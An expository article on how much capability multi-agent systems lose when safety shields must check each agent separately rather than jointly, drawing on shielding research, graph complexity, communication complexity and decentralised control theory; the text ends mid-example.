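# How much capability is lost when safety constraints must be checkable per agent

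## What a per-agent safety check is and how its cost is measured

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act at the same time in a shared environment. Examples include robots in a warehouse, cars in a convoy, and software agents working on one code base. At each step, every agent picks an action, and together these form the team's joint action. Safety often depends on the joint action rather than on any single agent's action. For example, either of two robots can safely enter an empty crossing alone, but they collide if both enter at once. The safe set is the set of joint actions that satisfy the safety requirement in a given state, and a safety check is a mechanism that keeps the joint action inside that set.

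A joint check collects every agent's proposed action and tests the combination. It can approve every safe combination and no unsafe ones, but every agent has to reach a common monitor and wait for the result at every step. A per-agent check tests one agent's action without access to what the others are choosing at that step. It needs no common monitor, but it may have to forbid actions that would have been harmless given what the other agents actually did.

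Each agent has its own list of allowed actions, and nobody compares the agents' choices, so any combination of listed actions can occur. These combinations form a product set (also called Cartesian, rectangular or factorised), which is agent 1's list times agent 2's list, and so on. A check, or a set of checks, is sound if it never allows an unsafe joint action. For separate checks, this means the whole product set must lie inside the set of safe joint actions. If that safe set is not itself a product, the checks must also block some safe joint actions.

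### How a shield works

Most of the exact definitions come from research on shields. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while an agent learns or acts. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. The designer supplies a model of how the world can change and a set of states to avoid. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) builds on a standard construction from game theory. The construction marks the forbidden states, then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. In each unmarked state, the shield allows only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked. The shield may therefore stop a car from accelerating long before a crash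 would happen.

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-shield overrides the agent's choice if necessary. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, say that either kind should be safe and permissive. A safe shield ensures that the requirement holds whatever policy (rule for choosing actions) the agent follows. A permissive shield, in the strongest sense, never interferes with a policy that was already safe. For a single decision-maker and a requirement that bad states never occur, a shield can have both properties. Brorholt and colleagues add that this best shield is unique, because merging all the valid shields produces another valid shield. If one shield allows braking in some state and another allows coasting, a shield that allows both is still valid.

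Merging fails when the danger comes from a combination of actions. Heck and colleagues show this with a single agent and a requirement that allows some risk. The agent ends up by chance in one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of disaster may not exceed one half. The agent may therefore plan to take the fatal action in one state, but not in both. The shield observes only the state the agent has reached, so it has to forbid the fatal action in at least one state, which blocks a safe policy. Separate checks on two agents face the same problem, with the agents in place of the two states.

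A central shield for a team treats all the agents as one player that chooses joint actions, whereas per-agent shields check each agent's actions separately. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) identifies two properties needed to split a central shield into per-agent ones. The allowed joint actions must form a product set, and each agent's shield must be able to update its internal state without being told what the others did. The "factored shield" in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) covers part of the state space and jointly checks the actions of whichever agents are in it, whereas other authors use "factorised shield" for a set of per-agent shields.

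### Two agents, two actions

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) provides the smallest case in which separate checks lose something. Two agents each pick 0 or 1. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe, and among the safe pairs, (1,0) gives the team the highest reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards are 10 for (1,0), 6 for (0,1), 4 for (0,0) and 12 for the unsafe (1,1).

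A joint check allows all three safe pairs, and the team earns 10. One per-agent check allows an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate chooses. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, since the other might also pick 1. Only (0,0) is left, and the team earns 4.

Melcer and colleagues build per-agent shields with a different procedure, which starts from one safe joint action and goes through the agents in turn, adding an action to an agent's list only if every combination this creates is safe. If it starts from (0,0) and takes agent 1 first, it adds action 1 to agent 1's list because (1,0) is safe. It then leaves action 1 off agent 2's list because adding it would create (1,1), which is unsafe. The shield therefore allows (0,0) and (1,0), and no value is lost. Agent 1 has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. If the procedure took agent 2 first, it would allow (0,0) and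 (0,1), and the team would earn 6.

| Check | Allowed pairs | Share of safe pairs | Best value | Loss against the joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint check | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | 3 of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe against every teammate choice | (0,0) | 1 of 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 1 has priority | (0,0), (1,0) | 2 of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 2 has priority | (0,0), (0,1) | 2 of 3 | 6 | 4 |
| One pair fixed in advance | (1,0) | 1 of 3 | 10 | 0 |

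All four per-agent checks are sound, but their losses range from nothing to 60% of the value, so a figure for the loss is incomplete without the rule used. The strict rule requires no assumptions about teammates. The priority rules require that who gives way to whom is settled before the agents start, and that every agent keeps to it. If agent 2 promises always to pick 0 and agent 1's check may rely on that promise, this contract leads to the same two pairs as priority for agent 1.

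The spread also appears outside toy tables. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, placed two agents on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles and let them move at random among the actions their shields allowed. Both agents reached their targets in 5.1% of runs under a crude shield, which mostly made them stay put, and in 92.9% under a finer one. The agents could see equally far in both conditions, and neither shield allowed a collision.

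### Four losses that studies tend to mix

Suppose a team of shielded agents earns less than one hoped. Write V<sub>free</sub> for the best value with no safety requirement, V<sub>joint</sub> for the best under a joint check, V<sub>sep</sub> for the best under per-agent checks when every agent observes the full state, V<sub>local</sub> for the best when each agent and its check have only local observations, and V<sub>learned</sub> for what the trained team really earns. The shortfall then splits up:

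V<sub>free</sub> − V<sub>learned</sub> = (V<sub>free</sub> − V<sub>joint</sub>) + (V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub>) + (V<sub>sep</sub> − V<sub>local</sub>) + (V<sub>local</sub> − V<sub>learned</sub>)

The first bracket is the capability lost to safety itself. In the two-by-two example it is 2, the difference between 12 and 10, and no arrangement of checks can recover it. This loss can be large. As Heck and colleagues point out, a shield that tolerates no risk blocks every action with even a tiny chance of later disaster, which may be most of them. Comparing per-agent shields only with unshielded agents wrongly attributes this loss to splitting the shield. In one of the maze-like test maps of Melcer and colleagues, with random starting positions, unshielded agents averaged a return of 83.6 (with the occasional collision), agents under a central shield 78.6, and agents under per-agent shields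 76.1. Safety itself accounts for 5 of the 7.5 points lost, and splitting the shield accounts for the other 2.5.

The second bracket, V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub>, is the optimality gap. It measures how much capability a team loses because its safety constraints must be checkable agent by agent. It is never negative, because a joint check that approves the whole safe set allows everything that sound per-agent checks allow.

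Limited observation can reduce capability apart from any loss caused by agents choosing separately. Yang and Yoshida's grid experiment isolates this effect fairly well because it kept the type of shield fixed and varied how far the agents could see. Both agents reached their targets in 92.9% of runs with a view of two cells, 90.6% with one cell, and 29.5% with none. Each local shield tracks all the situations that fit its agent's observations and allows only actions that are acceptable in every one of them. Poorer observations fit more situations, so the shield allows fewer actions. For the blind agents, no allowed action remained in 32.5% of runs. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that much of the earlier shielding literature covered only settings in which all agents observe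 the same information, so that work could not have measured this loss.

The learning algorithm can also make errors. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) ran a standard test called the Climb Game alongside their study of maintenance planning. Two agents choose among three actions each. The best pair of actions earns the team 11 points, but if only one agent departs from it, the team can lose 30. Among the algorithms whose agents choose independently, one always settled for a pair that earns 7 points, and another usually did. Over 25 rounds, that pair earns 175 points out of a possible 275. Algorithms that learned a single joint policy scored 275. The shortfall is entirely a failure of learning, because no action is forbidden and two agents acting separately could have played the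 best pair every time.

Bhustali and colleagues define their "price of decentralization" as the extra cost of a decentralised policy relative to the best centralised one, and they say that it includes both the effects of limited information and control and the learner's errors. Most published comparisons also combine the two but don't say so. On another of Melcer and colleagues' maps, for example, agents averaged 83.3 under the central shield and 86.6 under the per-agent shields derived from it. A true optimality gap cannot be negative, so the gap of minus 3.3 must reflect training. Errors of that size presumably affect the other maps too, even though the gaps there have a plausible sign.

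### What studies report

Permissiveness is the share of safe joint actions that a check still allows. It is popular because researchers can compute it from the shield alone, without training. Some authors instead measure the size of each agent's list of allowed actions. Adalat and colleagues, for example, divide the number of actions an agent may still take by the number available to it. The difference between the two measures grows with team size. If each of ten agents keeps 90% of its actions, the team keeps 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of all joint actions.

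Lost return is the drop in the team's reward, and it is the measure closest to the optimality gap. When it is given as a percentage, it depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 90 to every entry in the two-by-two example turns a loss of 6 in 10 into a loss of 6 in 100, although the behaviour is unchanged. Lost return also has to be measured against the best centralised value, which is hard to compute because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Bhustali and colleagues could compute this value for at most four components. Exact figures for lost return therefore come mostly from very small teams.

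Neither measure predicts the other. Suppose two agents have ten actions each, numbered 0 to 9, and (9,9) is the only unsafe pair, which leaves 99 safe ones. Suppose also that (0,9) is worth 100 and every other safe pair is worth 1. Giving agent 1 priority removes action 9 from agent 2's list. This keeps 90 of the 99 safe pairs, a permissiveness of 91%, but the best available value falls from 100 to 1, a 99% loss. Giving agent 2 priority also keeps 90 pairs but loses no value. Fixing (0,9) in advance keeps only one pair and also loses no value. The loss depends on whether the best joint action remains available, while permissiveness weights all safe pairs equally. This matters in practice because Yang and Yoshida's method selects the largest product set inside the safe set.

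Averaging over states can also hide losses concentrated in the states that matter most. The collision shields of Melcer and colleagues allowed an average of 22.07 joint actions per state, against 23.30 for the central shield, so permissiveness was about 95%. The missing actions are in states where the agents are close together, and in a narrow passage those states may decide the outcome. On one map with random starts, the average return fell from 88.4 to 80.3, about 9%. The standard error on the lower figure is 3.5, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

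Some studies report cases in which no sound per-agent check exists. Brorholt and colleagues describe a line of cars in which each must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A car cannot stop the one behind from ramming it, and once damaged it cannot guarantee its own distance. Every controlled car except the last therefore has no valid shield unless it can make assumptions about the car behind. However, Melcer and colleagues observe that wherever a central shield exists and all agents can tell which state they are in, the designer can fix one safe joint action per state in advance. This counts as a sound set of per-agent checks, though a useless one if the actions are poor. A report that no check exists therefore means either that none exists under a stricter rule, usually that each agent must stay safe whatever its teammates do, or that the agents observe too little.

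These cases also distort averages, because a mean taken only over environments where per-agent shields could run leaves out the ones where separate checking fared worst. The strict rule produced no shield in three of the six environments tested by Adalat and colleagues. In two of the three, they left the ordinary per-agent shields out of the comparison. In the third, where two agents hold doors open while a runner crosses to a goal, the researchers substituted a rule that keeps the runner away from the doors altogether. The same impossibility therefore appears as a missing entry in two environments and as a low return in the third.

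The last measure, benign tasks refused, is used for teams of language-model agents. Their actions are messages, commands and edits, so nobody can list all the safe combinations and count how many the check allows. Evaluators instead give the team tasks known to be harmless and record how many the check blocks. This rate depends on the choice of tasks, and it includes misjudgements that a joint monitor, which sees the whole team, would also make. To attribute refusals to per-agent checking, evaluators have to run a joint monitor on the same tasks, set to catch the same share of violations, and compare the refusal rates.

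## The mathematics: which safe joint actions separate permissions can keep

Whether separate checks reduce capability depends first on the shape of the safe set. If every agent can recognise the state and the agents exchange no messages before they act, choosing sound separate checks for that state means choosing one product set inside the safe set. A product set gives each agent a list of actions and contains every combination of actions from those lists. Each agent's list contains every action its check would ever permit in that state. This holds even if a check uses the agent's memory, its private information or a private coin toss, as long as these are independent across agents. Conversely, the designer can turn any product set inside the safe set into sound checks by giving each agent its own list.

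The independence condition matters because agents with correlated information can have more than one product set. If two drivers see the same traffic light, their checks can permit one pair of lists on red and another on green, which gives each colour its own product set. Clocks, published timetables and messages work the same way.

Calculations below that name no source are original derivations. They are short enough to check by hand.

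### Four requirements

Independent limits are the easiest safety requirements to split among agents. If each robot in a warehouse has its own speed limit, and no robot's speed changes what is safe for another, the set of safe joint actions is a product set. Separate checks then keep every safe joint action, however many robots there are. Melcer and colleagues observe that safe sets usually have this form in states where the agents are not in contention.

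Suppose that at most one of n agents may act at each step, as when n robots share a narrow bridge. There are n + 1 safe joint actions, since either everyone stays idle or exactly one agent acts. If two agents had "act" on their lists, both could act at once, so at most one agent's list can include it. The largest safe product set therefore contains two joint actions, one in which that agent acts while the others stay idle and one in which everyone stays idle. With ten agents, separate checks keep 2 of the 11 safe joint actions.

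Loosening the limit at first lowers the share of safe joint actions that the checks keep. If at most k agents may act, the best the designer can do is choose k agents who may act freely, which keeps 2<sup>k</sup> joint actions. With ten agents and k = 4, that is 16 of the 386 safe joint actions, or 4%, a smaller share than for k = 1. The share recovers only when the limit rules out very few joint actions. For k = 9, where the only unsafe joint action is all ten agents acting together, the checks keep 512 of 1,023.

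A requirement that an even number of agents act is harsher. Melcer and colleagues use it as their example of a rule under which agents must either communicate or settle on a single joint action in advance. Half of the 2<sup>n</sup> joint actions, or 2<sup>n−1</sup>, are safe. But if any agent were permitted both to act and to refrain, it could switch while the others kept their actions, turning an even number into an odd one. Each agent can therefore be permitted only one action, so with ten agents only one of the 512 safe joint actions survives. The rule is artificial for a large team, but for two agents it describes ordinary situations, such as two robots carrying a table, who must both lift or both refrain.

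The last requirement concerns quantities. The agents draw power, bandwidth or money from a shared budget B, and their total may not exceed B. The safe set is a simplex (a triangle for two agents, a tetrahedron for three) with volume B<sup>n</sup>/n!. Separate checks give each agent a cap, and the caps may add up to at most B. The permitted region is then a box whose volume is the product of the caps. That product is largest when every cap equals B/n, so the share of the safe volume kept is

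(B/n)<sup>n</sup> ÷ (B<sup>n</sup>/n!) = n!/n<sup>n</sup>.

Lists with gaps do no better, because only the largest amount on each list matters for safety. *Parallelotopes of maximum volume in a simplex* (1999) shows that even a slanted box cannot fill more than n!/n<sup>n</sup> of a simplex, which is a stronger result than this argument needs. Lassak and Szarek (2026), in *Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies*, restate the result and add that the nth root of the inverse ratio stays below e, about 2.72, for every n. The volume therefore shrinks by a factor of less than e per agent, and these factors multiply across agents.

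| Requirement | Safe joint actions | Largest product set | Share kept, n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent limits | a product set | the same set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At most one agent acts | n + 1 | 2 | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| An even number act | 2<sup>n−1</sup> | 1 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Shared budget B | volume B<sup>n</sup>/n! | volume (B/n)<sup>n</sup> | 50% | 4% | 0.04% |

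The same geometry arises in engineering when separate groups design the parts of one machine. Each group wants a permitted interval for its own variable so that it can work without consulting the others. *On the Optimal Decomposition of High-Dimensional Solution Spaces of Complex Systems* (2018) reports that the boxes these intervals form "typically capture only a small portion" of the workable designs. It proposes giving permitted regions to pairs of variables instead, and tries this on a car chassis. In the budget example, if the ten agents are split into five pairs, and each pair is given a fifth of the budget and checked jointly, the share of the safe volume kept rises from 0.04% to 1.2%. It doubles once for each pair, but almost 99% of the safe volume is still lost.

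### From joint actions to value

Calculating the loss of value from these shares requires knowing what the actions are worth. We return to the rule that at most one agent acts, and assume each agent's gain from acting is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The gains are independent and change at every step, and each agent knows only its own.

A coordinator who sees all the gains lets the agent with the largest gain act. The largest of n such numbers is below x with probability x<sup>n</sup>, so its average is the integral of 1 − x<sup>n</sup> from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). Separate checks require choosing the agent in advance, and any agent chosen this way gains 0.5 on average. The loss is 25% with two agents and 45% with ten, and approaches 50% as the team grows.

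Taking turns does not raise the average gain. A timetable selects a different product set at each step, but it ignores the gains, so the average at each step is still 0.5. Taking turns does give each agent an equal share over a full round, whereas a fixed priority gives one agent everything. A lottery over agents has the same effect as taking turns. The result assumes that an opportunity disappears if nobody takes it. If a robot's errand can wait until the robot's turn at the bridge, part of the loss becomes delay.

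The loss depends on the spread of the gains as much as on the number of agents. If ten agents have gains between 0.9 and 1, it hardly matters who acts, and a fixed priority loses only 4% compared with a coordinator. If each agent instead has a gain of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the coordinator finds a useful action in 65% of steps, while a fixed priority produces one in 10%, a loss of 85%. In both cases the safe set is the same, and separate permissions keep 2 of its 11 joint actions.

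The shares of volume and value that equal caps keep differ even more under the shared budget. Suppose each unit of the budget is worth v<sub>i</sub> to agent i, where v<sub>i</sub> is again private and uniform between 0 and 1. The coordinator gives the whole budget to the agent with the highest v<sub>i</sub> and earns Bn/(n+1) on average, while equal caps earn B/2. With ten agents, equal caps keep 0.04% of the safe volume and 55% of the value, the same share of value as under the rule that at most one agent acts.

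Diminishing returns shrink the loss further. If agent i gains v<sub>i</sub>√x<sub>i</sub> from an amount x<sub>i</sub>, the coordinator's best split earns √(B·Σv<sub>i</sub>²), which averages at most √(Bn/3), while equal caps average √(Bn)/2. The ratio is at least √3/2, so equal caps lose at most about 13% on average, whatever the size of the team, even though the share of volume kept falls towards zero as the team grows. Splitting a shared budget therefore loses a lot of value when one agent could use nearly all of it well, but fairly little when every agent needs some.

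### A known best plan costs nothing

All of these losses can be avoided if every agent sees the full state, including the gains, and the designer already knows the best safe joint action in each state. The designer can then permit each agent only its part of that action, since a single joint action is a product set in which every list has one entry. The team earns exactly what it would earn under a joint check, whatever the structure of the safe set. For example, under the even-number rule with ten agents, the separate checks keep only 1 of the 512 safe joint actions but lose no value.

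The argument extends from one step to a whole task. Suppose a joint controller treats the team as a single decision-maker with a finite model and discounted rewards. One of its best policies then picks a fixed joint action in each state, and the designer can split that policy state by state. In the earlier decomposition, V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub> is therefore zero whenever the designer can choose the per-agent checks freely and knows enough to choose them well. Adalat and colleagues prove a related recovery result for contracts, under conditions on the contracts available.

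This is a serious objection to any claim that separate checking in itself reduces capability. The usual answer is that such a check is no longer only a safety check. Melcer and colleagues make this point about fixing one joint action in advance, which leaves the agents no freedom to explore or to improve their returns. Somebody has to solve the whole team's planning problem before writing the checks, and again when the goals change. But that answer concerns the method's convenience and how work is divided between designer and agents, and does not show that the safe set forces a loss.

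So the loss must come from something the designer or the agents lack. One candidate is private information, as in the example with private gains. Planning ahead doesn't help there, because the best joint action depends on each agent's gains, which the other agents cannot see and which change at every step.

Not knowing the best plan when writing the checks is a milder problem, because the designer can correct the checks later. Suppose each of ten agents has a fixed gain, but nobody knows the gains at the start. The designer lets each agent act once, then gives permanent permission to the one with the best result. Over 1,000 steps the team earns about 905 on average, against 909 for a coordinator who knew the gains from the start. That is a loss of half a percent, compared with 45% when the gains change at every step. The loss from not knowing the gains would be much larger if the designer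 could never revise the checks, or if trying out an action were slow or expensive.

Distrust of teammates is a separate problem. A check built around a known plan lets agent 1 cross the bridge only because agent 2's check holds agent 2 back, and agent 1 cannot rely on that if agent 2 runs another company's software without a check. The strict rule from the two-by-two example instead requires an action to be safe whatever the teammates do. With three or more agents and room for only one to act, even staying idle fails this test, because two others might act together. If one agent may act whenever it likes, the only safe option is to keep everyone else idle. No check on the remaining agents can make the team safe if two may act this way, and a better plan would not help, because the problem is the missing check on those two.

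### Why the best product set is hard to find

A designer who doesn't know the best plan may still want to leave the agents as much freedom as possible, which means finding the largest product set inside the safe set. For two agents, this is a known graph problem. The graph has a dot on the left for each action of agent 1, a dot on the right for each action of agent 2, and a line between two dots if their actions are safe together. A product set inside the safe set is a group of left dots and a group of right dots in which every left dot is joined to every right dot. Graph theorists call this a biclique, and its number of lines is the number of joint actions that the checks allow.

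Peeters (2003) proved in *The maximum edge biclique problem is NP-complete* that deciding whether a graph of this kind contains a biclique with at least K lines is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every safe set in time that grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network of 2K nodes contains K nodes that are all linked to each other. In the shield version, agent 1's actions are the nodes. Agent 2's actions are the links, plus ½K² − K filler actions that are safe with everything. A node and a link are safe together unless the node is an end of the link, so if agent 1 keeps a node, agent 2 must drop every link that touches it. If the network contains the clique, agent 1 can keep the K nodes outside it while agent 2 keeps the filler and all the links inside it, which gives K³ − 1.5K²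 safe pairs. Peeters shows that no biclique reaches this number if the network has no such clique. Finding the two lists that keep the most safe pairs is thus at least as hard as the clique problem.

The difficulty depends on what the designer counts. Peeters notes that an algorithm based on matching can maximise the number of dots, and so the combined length of the two lists, in polynomial time. Ranking product sets by combined list length can give a very different result from ranking them by the number of joint actions. Suppose each agent has ten actions, and compare two product sets. In the first, agent 1 keeps one action and agent 2 keeps all ten, which makes eleven list entries and ten joint actions. In the second, each agent keeps five, which makes ten list entries and 25 joint actions. The matching algorithm would select the first set over the second, although the first allows fewer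 than half as many joint actions.

The search is also NP-complete when the lists must be equally long. *Hardness of approximation of the Balanced Complete Bipartite Subgraph problem* (Feige and Kogan, 2004) shows that, under an assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve the logic problem 3-SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2<sup>(log n)<sup>δ</sup></sup> of the best balanced biclique, for some constant δ above zero. That factor grows without limit as the graph grows.

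These results hardly matter for small teams. Yang and Yoshida pick a largest product set in their grid experiments, where two or three agents have five actions each. For two agents, a program can try all 31 non-empty lists of actions for agent 1, since each one determines the longest list that agent 2 can have. For ten agents, the same method needs 31<sup>9</sup> trials in each state, about 26 trillion. Designers of larger systems therefore settle for a product set that they cannot enlarge by adding one more action. Such a set is easy to build step by step, but it may be far from the largest.

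Maximising the total value of the permitted joint actions, rather than their number, is also NP-complete, according to earlier work that Peeters cites. The known-plan argument does not avoid the difficulty, because it replaces the search for a large product set with the search for a best joint plan, which can be hard for other reasons.

### What a few shared bits can recover

Agents that can exchange a little information before acting are not limited to one product set. Communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together, explains how many they gain. It calls a product set a combinatorial rectangle. *More on Covers* (Kushilevitz and Nisan, 2009) states that every communication protocol divides the possible inputs into rectangles. A bit that agent 1 sends depends only on agent 1's own information and on earlier messages, so it splits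 agent 1's possible situations into two groups and leaves agent 2's unchanged, which turns one rectangle into two. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state that c bits therefore produce at most 2<sup>c</sup> rectangles.

In a safety check, b shared bits can select among at most 2<sup>b</sup> product sets, each of which must lie inside the safe set. If at least k such product sets are needed to cover the safe set, then making every safe joint action available requires at least log<sub>2</sub> k bits.

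If at most one of n agents may act, n product sets cover every safe joint action, one for each agent that might have permission. Fewer are not enough, because a product set that lets either of two agents act also lets both act at once, which is unsafe. Announcing which set is in use takes log<sub>2</sub> n bits, rounded up, or 4 bits for ten agents. The even-number rule needs a separate product set for each of its 2<sup>n−1</sup> safe joint actions, so it takes n − 1 bits. The agents can manage with exactly that many by deciding in order. Each agent before the last tells the next whether the number acting so far is odd or even, and the last agent chooses the action that makes the total even. For ten agents, nine bits raise the share of safe joint actions available from 0.2% to 100%.

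When the budget is continuous, no fixed number of bits can make available every way of spending the whole budget. There are infinitely many such ways, and no two of them can lie in the same box, because a box that contains both also contains a combination that overspends. If the budget comes in ten whole units for ten agents, there are 92,378 ways to spend it fully, and 17 bits are enough to announce one.

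These figures are for the case where somebody already knows which product set is best. When that knowledge is spread over the team, finding the best set takes more communication than announcing it. Kushilevitz and Nisan give an example of a division into rectangles that no protocol can produce, because whichever party speaks first must cut through one of the rectangles. For two parties, the extra communication is limited. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, if a division into 2<sup>c</sup> suitable rectangles exists, some protocol needs only on the order of c² bits.

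In the example with private gains, a little communication recovers most of the loss. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies the sale of one item to bidders who each know privately what it is worth to them. At most one bidder can receive the item, so the mathematics is the same as for a team in which at most one agent may act. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, the item's average value to the bidder who receives it is 0.5 without messages and 0.667 with full information. One bit from each bidder raises the average from 0.5 to 0.648, which recovers eight ninths of the difference.

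The best rule treats the two bidders differently. The first bidder reports whether its value is above 1/3, and the second reports whether its value is above 2/3. The first wins if it answers yes and the second answers no. Otherwise, the second wins. Each threshold equals the other bidder's average value when the threshold decides the outcome. The best rule that treats both bidders alike reaches only 0.625. Two agents can also reach 0.625 with a single bit in total if agent 1 acts when its gain is above one half and agent 2 acts when it hears that agent 1 will not.

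For larger teams, Blumrosen and colleagues show that with one bit per bidder and uniform values, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of bidders. Their recursion for the thresholds can be applied to ten agents in a fixed order. Each of the first nine reports whether its gain is above its own threshold, and the first to say yes acts. If all nine say no, the tenth acts. If a team earns v on average, adding an agent with threshold v at the front of the order raises the average to (1 + v²)/2. Starting from 0.5 for a single agent, ten agents reach 0.861, against 0.909 for the coordinator. The nine bits used at each step therefore cut the loss from 45%, when no agent reports, to about 5%. Someone who already knew which agent had the largest gain could name it with four bits.

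Longer messages remove most of the remaining loss. If each of two bidders can send k different messages, the loss under the best rule is exactly 1/(6(2k − 1)²), so each further bit cuts it to roughly a quarter. With one bit each, letting the second bidder hear the first before replying raises the average only from 0.648 to just over 0.65. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that, for n bidders, any protocol with turns that uses m bits in total can be replaced by a simultaneous one that does at least as well with fewer than nm bits. For many other problems, speaking in turn reduces the number of bits needed exponentially.

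These recoveries depend on honest reports and reliable delivery. A false report reduces value but not safety, since the rule still names exactly one agent. Self-interested bidders may have reasons to lie, but Blumrosen and colleagues show that suitable payments remove those reasons without any loss of value. A corrupted message is more dangerous, because two agents may then both conclude that it is their turn. If messages can be lost but not corrupted, agents can default to staying idle unless they have received every report. This keeps the bridge safe, because at most one agent ever has permission. The even-number rule has no such default, since one agent that stays idle after missing a message can leave an odd number acting.

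## Decentralised control theory: what acting on local information costs

Separate checks need not reduce capability if every agent sees the full state and the designer knows the best plan. Few real teams meet these conditions. Each agent usually acts many times on its own partial observations, and its actions change what the others observe next. Control theorists have studied such decentralised systems since the 1960s. Their results mostly concern V<sub>sep</sub> − V<sub>local</sub>, the part of the shortfall that comes from limited observation.

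### Witsenhausen's two controllers

When a single controller remembers everything it has observed, the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic, the best control rule is affine. This means that each action is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. Engineers in the 1960s had a proof of this result, but Witsenhausen (1968) pointed out in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* that it covers only a single controller with full memory. He gave a problem with two controllers in which no affine rule is best.

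The problem starts with a random number x<sub>0</sub>, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x<sub>0</sub> exactly and adds a correction u<sub>1</sub>, which produces x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> + u<sub>1</sub> and incurs a penalty of k²u<sub>1</sub>². The second controller sees x<sub>1</sub> only with added noise of standard deviation 1, and subtracts a number u<sub>2</sub> from x<sub>1</sub>. The subtraction itself carries no penalty, but the team incurs a penalty equal to the square of whatever is left, (x<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>)².

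When k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the average cost is 1 if the first controller does nothing and the second subtracts its measurement, because only the noise is left. The average cost is also k²σ² = 1 if the first controller cancels x<sub>0</sub> completely. The best affine combination of the two approaches has an average cost of 1 − k² = 0.96, only 4% lower than either.

Witsenhausen's alternative has the first controller move x<sub>0</sub> to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, and the noise almost never causes a mistake. The average cost falls to 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's corrections. These corrections change the state and also make it easier for the second controller to identify through the noise.

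Mitter and Sahai extended this idea in *Information and control: Witsenhausen revisited* (1999) by using many levels instead of two. Suppose k = 0.01 and σ = 100, and the first controller moves x<sub>0</sub> to the nearest multiple of 10. No correction exceeds 5, so the average cost of the corrections is about 0.0008. The second controller rounds its observation to the nearest multiple of 10. It picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds 5 in size, and these errors add about 0.00006 to the average cost. The total is roughly 0.0009, while the best affine rule has a cost of 0.9999, over a thousand times as much. If k shrinks further while kσ stays at 1 and the spacing of the levels grows more slowly than 1/k, the cost of rounding approaches 0 and the affine cost approaches 1, so the ratio between them has no upper limit.

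This compares two kinds of local rule that use the same information. A central controller that saw x<sub>0</sub> could leave the first correction at zero, set u<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>0</sub> and have zero cost. In the example with k = 0.01, restricting the team to local information therefore raises its cost by less than 0.001, whereas also requiring affine rules raises it by almost 1. The problem shows that simple local rules can be arbitrarily bad when actions also carry information, but not that local control in general performs much worse than central control.

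The result extends beyond Witsenhausen's exact set-up. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the difficulty remains even if the controllers have a separate communication channel. They also study versions with bounded noise and with an adversary in place of chance. In both, rules based on rounding beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor and stay within a constant factor of the optimum. But the form of the cost function matters. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, show that affine rules are best in a family of similar problems whenever the cost function contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's contains one, because the second controller must match a number the first has changed.

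Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but could not find it. Researchers were still publishing work on the problem in 2025, such as *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*.

The problem contains no unsafe actions, so it bears on per-agent checks only indirectly. A designer who restricts the checks to a simple form, such as a fixed limit on each agent, may lose far more capability than the agents' limited view requires. A check can also destroy information that teammates rely on. In the rounding example, suppose a safety rule limited the first controller's corrections to 1. About four in five values of x<sub>0</sub> are more than 1 away from the nearest multiple of 10, so the rounding scheme would fail, although the rule looks harmless when applied to that controller alone.

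### Supervisors that each see part of the events

Other systems change through distinct events, such as a part arriving or a valve opening. In *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992), the designer states one requirement for the whole system, and several local supervisors enforce it. Each supervisor sees some of the events and can disable some of them. In the standard version, an event can occur only if every supervisor that controls it permits it.

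The central condition is coobservability. Whenever a controllable event could follow a legal history but would be illegal, at least one supervisor must be able to disable it and must have observed enough to rule out every history after which the event would be legal. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) restates the main theorem, which is that local supervisors can produce exactly the required behaviour, with every task still able to finish, if and only if that behaviour is coobservable and no uncontrollable event can lead out of it.

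Suppose two supervisors control a warehouse door, which opens only if both permit it. One of three trucks, A, B or C, arrives first.

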